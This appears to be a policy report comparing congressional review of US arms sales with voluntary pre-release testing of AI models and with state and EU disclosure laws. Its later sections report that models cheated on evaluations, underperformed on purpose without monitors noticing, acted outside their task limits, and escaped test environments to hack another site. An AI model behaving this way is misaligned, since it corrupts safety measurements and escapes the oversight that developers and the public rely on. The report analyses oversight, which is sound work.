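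| | NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | All other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 15 days | 30 days |
| Major equipment, such as aircraft and missiles | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defence goods and services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction (government sales only) | $300 million | $200 million |

If Congress does nothing, the government can sign the contract or issue the licence when the period ends. The period continues during a congressional recess.

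To object, members introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. In the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee has ten days to report on it. After that, a single senator who supports it can force a vote by moving to take it out of the committee. The House has no such rule for arms sales, so its Foreign Affairs Committee can decline to act on a resolution.

Congress originally had more power to stop a sale. Under the laws of the 1970s, it could do so with a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the President. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down this kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President.

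In 1986 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. A President would normally veto a resolution blocking the administration's sale, so opponents usually need two thirds of each house. If every member votes, the change raised the number they need from 51 senators and 218 representatives to 67 and 290.

Congress can also pass an ordinary law to stop a sale at any time before delivery. But once the two governments have signed a contract, cancelling it can damage relations and leave the United States owing money, so objecting during the waiting period does the least harm.

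### Votes before and after *Chadha*

In October 1981 the House voted against President Reagan's plan to sell radar planes and other equipment to Saudi Arabia. Under the old rule, a simple majority in the Senate would have blocked the sale. Reagan made written commitments about the sale, and the Senate resolution failed. In 1985 Congress passed a law requiring the President to certify, before delivering the planes, that those commitments had been met.

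In April 1986 Reagan proposed selling the Saudis 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers for shoulder-fired Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. The Senate voted 73 to 22 against the sale on day 28 of the thirty-day period, and the House voted 356 to 62 against it on day 29. Those majorities would have blocked the sale under the old rule, but Reagan vetoed the resolution and promised the same day to drop the Stingers. The Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short, and the rest of the sale went ahead. The concession probably saved the sale, and Reagan had reason to make it because an override was so close.

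In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three in July, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes five days later.

Later attempts did not get that far. In December 2020 the Senate refused to take up resolutions against selling drones, munitions and F-35 fighters to the UAE. In November 2024 no resolution against arms for Israel got more than 19 votes in the Senate, though one in July 2025 got 27. Congress had still not blocked any sale by resolution as of May 2026, according to a summary of an updated Congressional Research Service report (Legis1, 2026).

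### The review before the notice

Much of Congress's influence comes earlier, in an informal review that the Act does not mention. In a February 1976 letter to Senator Hubert Humphrey, the Defense Department promised to tell Congress about sales confidentially before giving formal notice. Since 2012 the State Department has told the two foreign affairs committees about a sale 20 to 40 days before formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Together with the formal wait, this can give Congress up to 70 days to review a sale.

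During the informal review, the chair and the senior minority member of each committee can ask questions, request changes or place a hold, which means refusing to clear the sale. Holds are not legally binding, and the administration may go ahead anyway. But the State Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the department generally did not send formal notice while a hold was in place. For years, this let a single committee leader delay a sale even though a majority of both houses could not stop it. *Eroding What’s Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*, from the Stimson Center, a think tank that studies security policy, describes holds as one of the few practical ways Congress can intervene.

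The longest well-known delay concerned Turkey's 2021 request to buy F-16 fighters. Senator Bob Menendez, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to clear the sale, and it was still on hold when he gave up the chair in 2023. The State Department sent formal notice of the $23 billion package in January 2024, just after Turkey ratified Sweden's NATO membership, as senators had demanded. The hold partly served the administration's aims, because it also wanted Sweden in NATO.

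Congress also helped end a sale of eight F-16s to Pakistan in 2016. A resolution to block the sale failed, but members objected to using American military aid to pay for the planes. The State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired when Pakistan did not accept it in time. Congress had more leverage over this sale because it controls the aid budget.

These cases are known because someone talked about them. Tina Kaidanow, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2017 that the review was confidential to protect relations with the buyer. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot count the sales that were changed or dropped at this stage. The Congressional Research Service says Congress has affected the timing and contents of some sales and may have dissuaded Presidents from proposing others, but it gives no numbers.

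Administrations have also gone ahead despite holds. In 2018 Menendez held up sales of precision-guided bombs to Saudi Arabia and the UAE over civilian deaths in Yemen. The hold lasted about a year, until the administration declared an emergency. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration overrode two more holds in 2025, one on weapons for Israel and one on weapons for the UAE. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had placed the hold on weapons for the UAE, which critics accuse of arming a militia in Sudan's civil war.

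Meeks objected again in September 2026, this time to a $2.8 billion sale to Israel that included 40,000 bombs of 2,000 pounds each. He said the administration had not given enough assurance that Israel would use them lawfully. ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026) reported that the objection was unlikely to affect the sale, because Secretary of State Marco Rubio could declare an emergency.

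### Sales below the threshold

Some sales never reach Congress because they are too small. In its 2020 review, the inspector general found that the State Department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE below the notice thresholds since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion. The average was about $2.7 million, far below any threshold for aircraft or missiles, and large armed forces need thousands of small orders for spare parts. The total is therefore weak evidence that anyone was splitting sales to avoid notice. More tellingly, some of the transfers contained parts for precision-guided bombs, which lawmakers had put on hold in transfers large enough to require notice.

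The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that the United States had approved more than 100 arms sales to Israel since the Gaza war began in October 2023, of which only two had become public. Some of the others may have been deliveries under older contracts that Congress had already reviewed.

One sale to Belgium shows that whether Congress gets notice can depend on how officials package an order. A 2026 *Notice of Proposed Issuance of Letter of Offer* in the Federal Register describes a purchase of radios and other equipment that had been worth $86.95 million, below the $100 million threshold for notifying Congress of a sale to a NATO member. The new total was $156.1 million. If Belgium had bought the extra $69 million of equipment under a separate contract, each contract would have been under the threshold. Congress was notified in this case, and nothing suggests that Belgium or the United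 States was trying to avoid notice.

Some lawmakers suspect that sales are deliberately split to avoid notice. congress.wiki (2025) describes a bill by Representative Warren Davidson that would make the State Department's inspector general report on payments structured this way. It would also raise many of the notice thresholds, including the one for ordinary defence goods, which would rise from $50 million to $83 million.

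### Emergencies

The President can skip the wait by telling Congress that an emergency requires an immediate sale "in the national security interests of the United States". The notice must include a detailed justification, but if Congress is unconvinced, its only remedy is to pass a law. Before 2019, Presidents had used the power for sales to Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia.

| Date | Buyers | What the emergency covered |
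|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Jordan | 22 transfers, including parts for guided bombs |
| April 2022, April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Ammunition, missile upkeep, three rocket launchers |
| December 2023 | Israel | Tank and artillery rounds |
| February 2025 | Israel | Bulldozers, bombs and guidance kits |
| March 2026 | Israel, UAE, Jordan, Kuwait | Bombs, radars, missiles, aircraft support |
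| May 2026 | Israel, Qatar, Kuwait, UAE | Air defence missiles, guided rockets, command systems |

The Standing's *State Department declares wartime emergency to bypass Congress* (2026) puts the March 2026 sales to the UAE, Kuwait and Jordan at more than $23 billion in 11 packages, though the Congressional Research Service lists only six emergency notices for those countries. The May sales came to $8.6 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026). When the Biden administration used the power for Israel in December 2023, PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) could still call such declarations rare.

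Some of these emergencies are easier to defend than others. Ukraine was fighting off an invasion, and in 2026 the Gulf states needed air defences during a war with Iran and the fragile ceasefire that followed. The 2019 declaration is harder to justify because it included an agreement to make bomb components in Saudi Arabia. Setting up production takes far longer than thirty days, so the wait would have made little difference. Even in the Gulf case, the buyers and the United States had not settled final quantities and prices in May 2026.

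An emergency declaration can also be used more than a year after it is made. In February 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that it would send Israel 10,000 more artillery shells under a sale that the Biden administration had declared urgent in December 2023.

### Raising the thresholds

Congress set the $14 million and $50 million thresholds in 1981 and has not raised them since, whereas the merger threshold rises each year. Inflation has therefore steadily brought smaller sales under review. Fourteen million dollars in 1981 was worth roughly $50 million in 2026 prices.

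In July 2025 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 27 to 23, along party lines, to raise the $14 million threshold to $30 million. For NATO and a few other close allies, the bill would raise the $25 million threshold to $105 million, compared with the $55 million or more that the administration had requested. Colby Goodman of Transparency International U.S. called the bill one of the largest rollbacks of arms oversight in 50 years (Shetty 2025, *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*). He also argued that it would not speed up sales, because most delays occur inside the executive branch.

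Inflation justifies part of the increase. The new $30 million threshold would be lower in real terms than the one Congress chose in 1981. But the $25 million threshold that Congress set for allies in 2002 would be about $45 million today, less than half of what the committee approved.

The old figures were still in force in May 2026. In June, *Amendments to Arms Export Control Act* (Zinke, 2026) proposed replacing them with $30 million and $55 million, close to what the administration had asked for. Another change exempts sales by type. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*, the defence bill for fiscal 2026 ends notice to Congress for items that Australia and Britain can receive without a licence under AUKUS, their defence pact with the United States.

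Higher thresholds would also keep more sales out of public view. According to an earlier Stimson Center article on a similar proposal, the notice process was essential to drawing attention to the 2019 Gulf sales, even though it did not stop them.

### What gives a hold its force

The formal wait has never led to a blocked sale, and the real bargaining takes place beforehand, but that bargaining may work only because the formal stage follows it. Formal notice makes a sale public, and any senator can then force a vote that embarrasses the buyer, so an administration has a reason to settle objections in private. The timing of the 1976 letter fits this explanation, because the Defense Department offered advance notice when Congress could still veto sales by simple majority.

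Administrations went on respecting holds for decades after *Chadha* weakened Congress's power to block sales, and the Biden administration left the Turkish sale on hold for more than two years. The threat of being blocked therefore doesn't fully explain why holds work. Committee leaders can make trouble in other ways, such as delaying the State Department's nominees, so a President may prefer to avoid the fight.

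The UAE sale in 2025 is the best test, because the administration did not declare an emergency. It gave formal notice despite Meeks's hold and waited, and in June the Senate rejected a resolution to stop the sale. Even with the formal stage fully in place, the hold had no force. A wait seems to help the reviewers only when the President expects political consequences for ignoring them, and a Congress controlled by the President's own party is unlikely to impose any.

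Once Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, they will be able to bring a disapproval resolution to the House floor without a Republican committee chair blocking it. They will also write the bills that fund the State Department, but they would still need 67 senators to override a veto.

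## Voluntary testing of AI models before release

American and British government institutes test AI models before release with the developer's agreement. The arrangement resembles the informal review of arms sales, which rests on a 1976 letter and habit. The institutes cannot delay a release, and a company can stop taking part at any time.

### From promises to agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that independent experts would help test their models before release, but they did not commit to a minimum time for the testing. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute that November, and the United States soon set up an institute with the same name. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is called CAISI.

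OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but they did not provide for public reporting or include the other leading developers. Late that year, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested the abilities of a version of OpenAI's o1 in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and gave OpenAI their first findings before the release.

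On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

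### How long testers had

Testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023 but only days with o3 in April 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some testers had less than a week, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

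Besides the government institutes, the main testers are METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception.

| Model and tester | Time | Version and access | What testers found | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 series, 2024 (METR) | About 10 days | Early versions | Strong ability, with no clear upper limit | No change reported |
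| o3, 2025 (METR) | "Relatively short" | Simple test software only | Cheating on some tests; scores probably too low | No change reported |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 (AISI) | Unclear | A configuration fault blocked the final check | Completed a simulated 32-step attack; a failure in the safeguards | Updated the safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 (METR) | Not stated | Final version, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | Too much cheating to measure its ability | No change reported |
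| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (AISI) | Unclear | Tested before release | Sometimes acted outside the limits of its task | Monitoring of all tool use, adopted for wider reasons |

METR judged its time with the o1 models and o3 too short for a firm answer. Many of the o1 models' failures looked fixable with more work on the test software, so METR could not say how capable the models might be. It also expected o3 to score higher with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A rushed test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but it takes much longer to establish what the model can't do, which a company needs to know when deciding on a release.

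The GPT-5.5 test is the clearest case of a finding that led to a fix. AISI found a failure in the safeguards, and OpenAI updated them. But a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A waiting period would need to leave time for this second check. Here it might have taken only a few more days, but AISI had no power to ask for them.

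The problem AISI found in GPT-6 Astra was harder to fix. In a minority of cases the model took actions outside its task even after testers had spelled out the limits, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. These included simulated attacks on software that other programs depend on. OpenAI released Astra with a system that monitors its tool use for signs of misbehaviour. The company based the system's design on its experience of using the model internally, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

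OpenAI also imposed a kind of wait on itself. Staff could not use Astra until it passed alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards. No outside authority decided how long the period of restricted use lasted.

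### What uses up the days

Testers first have to connect the model to software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it run commands, read files and try again after a mistake. A poor scaffold makes a capable model look weak, and METR found that small changes to its scaffold substantially raised the o1 models' performance. Drawing out everything a model can do, called elicitation, is mostly this sort of trial and error. Developers can save testers some of this work. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a setup guide for its coding agent, Codex.

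Testers then need many runs, because the same model may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated intrusion into a company network in two of ten attempts. Suppose another model would succeed one time in twenty. It would have about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of failing ten attempts in a row, so testers who stopped there would probably conclude that it could not do the task. They would need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, and a patient attacker could keep trying until the model succeeded.

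AISI's second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, shows that a company relying on such a verdict can be wrong within weeks. When AISI reported on GPT-5.5, no model had completed it. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI had already tested, had completed both simulations. Either a newer version of the model or more attempts would explain the change.

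Testing for biological risk can take longer still. The most direct method is to recruit people without specialist training, give half of them the model, and compare how far each group gets with a laboratory task. Written tests are faster. OpenAI lists one, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, among the benchmarks that outsiders run on its models. But a good score on such a test is weak evidence that the model could guide a beginner through laboratory work.

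Models can also spoil a measurement by cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a series of software tasks and found that it exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

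| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Throw those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI progress. So the outside test added little to what OpenAI already knew about the most important question. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

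Developers also keep training and adjusting a model until close to its release, so testers with early access often get an unfinished version, as they did with o1. If they wait for the final version, their results are more relevant but they have fewer days to test. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, though METR did not say how long it had to test it.

The hardest problem is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may have been worse at noticing tests, or may have noticed them without writing it down. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors catching it. This evidence comes largely from experiments in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors.

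METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to hide its misbehaviour. METR argues that telling whether a model has improved or is hiding misbehaviour requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which testing just before release does not provide. Thirty extra days would help with scaffolds, repeated runs and checking fixes, but much less with detecting hidden misbehaviour.

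METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The exercise was not tied to a launch, so the testers had no release deadline. It also covered internal deployment, which may begin well before a review just ahead of public release.

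### What testers may see and say

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators often have little time, limited access to the model and limited information, which makes their results less reliable. A tester who can only send questions and read replies may never learn why a model gave an answer.

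Testers also depend on the developer for permission to publish. METR worked on Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR understood that the reviewers were checking for secrets, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight. The worst findings could be the ones that rely most on confidential information, so a public record made up of approved reports may make models look safer than they are.

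### Who does the testing

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased advanced models, but the total appears to include models already on the market. It also doesn't measure how often developers changed anything as a result. NIST says the agreements drive voluntary improvements to products but gives no example.

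CAISI's budget is $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way. That is less than one percent of what the FDA spent on reviewing drugs in fiscal 2025, though the FDA handles far more products. Sexton wants mandatory testing and so has a reason to stress the shortage of money, but the complaint comes from both sides of politics. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, also wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI.

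The British government provided £100 million in start-up funding in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. AISI has a standing set of 95 cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty, as well as simulated networks, so it can test each new model without designing a test from scratch. That could save time, much as a familiar filing format does for FDA reviewers.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April, the company gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The wait was meant to give them time to fix flaws before attackers had a model as good.

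About 150 more organisations joined on 2 June, many of them in power, water and healthcare. A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards. Defenders therefore had about nine weeks between the first restricted access and general release, close to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a different purpose.

Finding flaws was the easy part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month the partners found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

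These companies could repair their own code, but much of the software they rely on is open source and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned that software itself and sent the maintainers reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many of those reports had led to a fix by May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later count.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
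|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6 percent | 12 percent |

Between those dates, the number of reports grew more than six times as fast as the number of patches. Part of the gap was ordinary delay, because many reports were recent. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The other bottleneck was a shortage of people to check the findings before they were sent. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

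Critics say the programme achieved much less than Anthropic suggested. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated that figure in the trade press. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German technology site, traced the difference to how each side counts. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of what defenders repaired, but it leaves out what partners fixed privately in their own products, which may be most of the benefit.

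VulnCheck is more persuasive about the quality of the reports. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that check, some because maintainers asked for unchecked findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but curl's maintainers did the extra work of assessing the reports.

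VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the count would also be low if giving defenders a head start had worked, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

How long such a head start lasts depends on competitors. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By that date, AISI had already tested GPT-5.5, which passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level cybersecurity tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. The difference could be due to chance, but the results suggest that at least one rival had caught up while most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

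## AI laws that require filings at or near release

The British and American institutes can test a model only with the developer's agreement. The European Union and three American states require some filings about frontier models, but none of their laws makes a company wait before release. China does make companies wait, and its system is closer to drug approval.

| Rule | What the company files | Latest date | Wait before release? | Status in December 2026 |
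|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission that a model meets the threshold | Two weeks after the company knows it will | No | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model report to the Commission's AI Office | Release, or up to 15 business days later | No | Open for signature since 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Public transparency report | Release | No | In force since January 2026 |
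| New York, RAISE Act | Public transparency report, plus a statement about the company | Release; the statement comes first | No | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Release; the statement comes first | No | Starts January 2027, audits in 2028 |
| China, Interim Measures | Safety assessment and test materials | Before public launch | Yes, until approval | In force since August 2023 |

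### Europe's two filings

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, though people dispute whether computing power is the right criterion. Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that no company reported.

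The notice can come early because it is triggered by the computing used in training, not by release. A training run that takes about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP passes 10^25 on day 12. Even a company that had not expected to cross that threshold would have to notify the Commission by day 26, three months before the end of training. That is longer than the 30 days in the American order, but the Commission would have no finished model to examine. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold.

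Information about the risks comes later, in a model report. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that follows the code's safety chapter writes a report on what the model can do, what risks the company found, how it reduced them and why it thinks the release is acceptable. The AI Office should get the report by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. Customers could then use the model for three weeks before the regulator receives the full assessment.

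The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to Sorbonne University's copy of the *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can now demand documents, test models, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

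So the Commission has a kind of hold power but no guaranteed time to decide whether to use it. The legal duties are also unsettled. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

### California: publish by release day

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Each company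 chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and the law then requires it to follow them.

The company must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new or substantially changed model. The report summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law sets no minimum amount of outside testing. Companies can meet the duty with a system card, the technical document that the leading developers already published at launch. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU instead calls for disclosure directly to regulators. California's law lets anyone check the report, but companies can redact trade secrets and security details.

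Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company could therefore use a new model internally for most of a quarter before the state learned about it.

SB 53 does not let the state stop or postpone a release. The Attorney General can win at most $1 million per violation in court. A company that failed to report a merger could owe that much after 19 days. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "disclosure of intentions". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of some models and required audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same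 pattern in other states, where the strictest bills failed and the ones that passed mirrored existing industry practice.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law in its definitions, duties and penalties, until Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment that aligned the two laws, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

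The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a transparency report by release. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

New York also prohibits a large developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only has to give the company's name, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company renews it every two years unless something changes. A developer could release several models under one statement without telling the state anything new about their abilities.

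Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent yearly audits of frontier developers. The law's disclosure statement is due from January 2027, but developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

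The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and requires that the auditor see unredacted documents. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

An auditor with that access could have settled some of the disputes that outsiders now argue about using public documents. But auditors review a year of compliance with the law and the company's own framework, rather than checking each model before release. If a company skipped a safeguard for a model released in February, an auditor might not find out until the following winter.

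A federal law could also override all three state laws. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The first year in California

Only California's law has been in force long enough to have a record. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, before the law took effect, and OpenAI released a safety report alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A missing report would be easy to spot because a public release is more visible than a small merger. Completeness is harder to judge. SB 53 does not require any agency to check or count the transparency reports, and the first official figures, due from January 2027, will give only anonymised totals for safety incidents and whistleblower complaints.

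The GPT-5.3-Codex report led to the first public accusation that a company had broken the law. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the report released with the model had clarified it. The company also said it had no definitive way to measure this independence, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement.

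Whoever was right, OpenAI had written the rule and then explained its meaning on the day it released the model. If it had published the report two weeks earlier, the Midas Project could have raised the same objection while OpenAI still had time to add the safeguards. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public could not tell whether anyone with legal power was investigating.

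A more serious gap in SB 53 appeared in July, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

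Three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A model can therefore break out of containment and hack another company without anyone having to report it to the state.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The company had opposed SB 1047 and did not back SB 53 until Newsom signed it. The Next Web reports the more cynical view of Pranav Dixit of Business Insider that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The proposal would still close a gap, because the July models were dangerous before they had a release date.

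The most serious criticism of SB 53 is that it provides no systematic way to verify what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. So far that looks right, because the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint came from a watchdog group reading public documents. AEI, a conservative think tank, defends mandatory transparency in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

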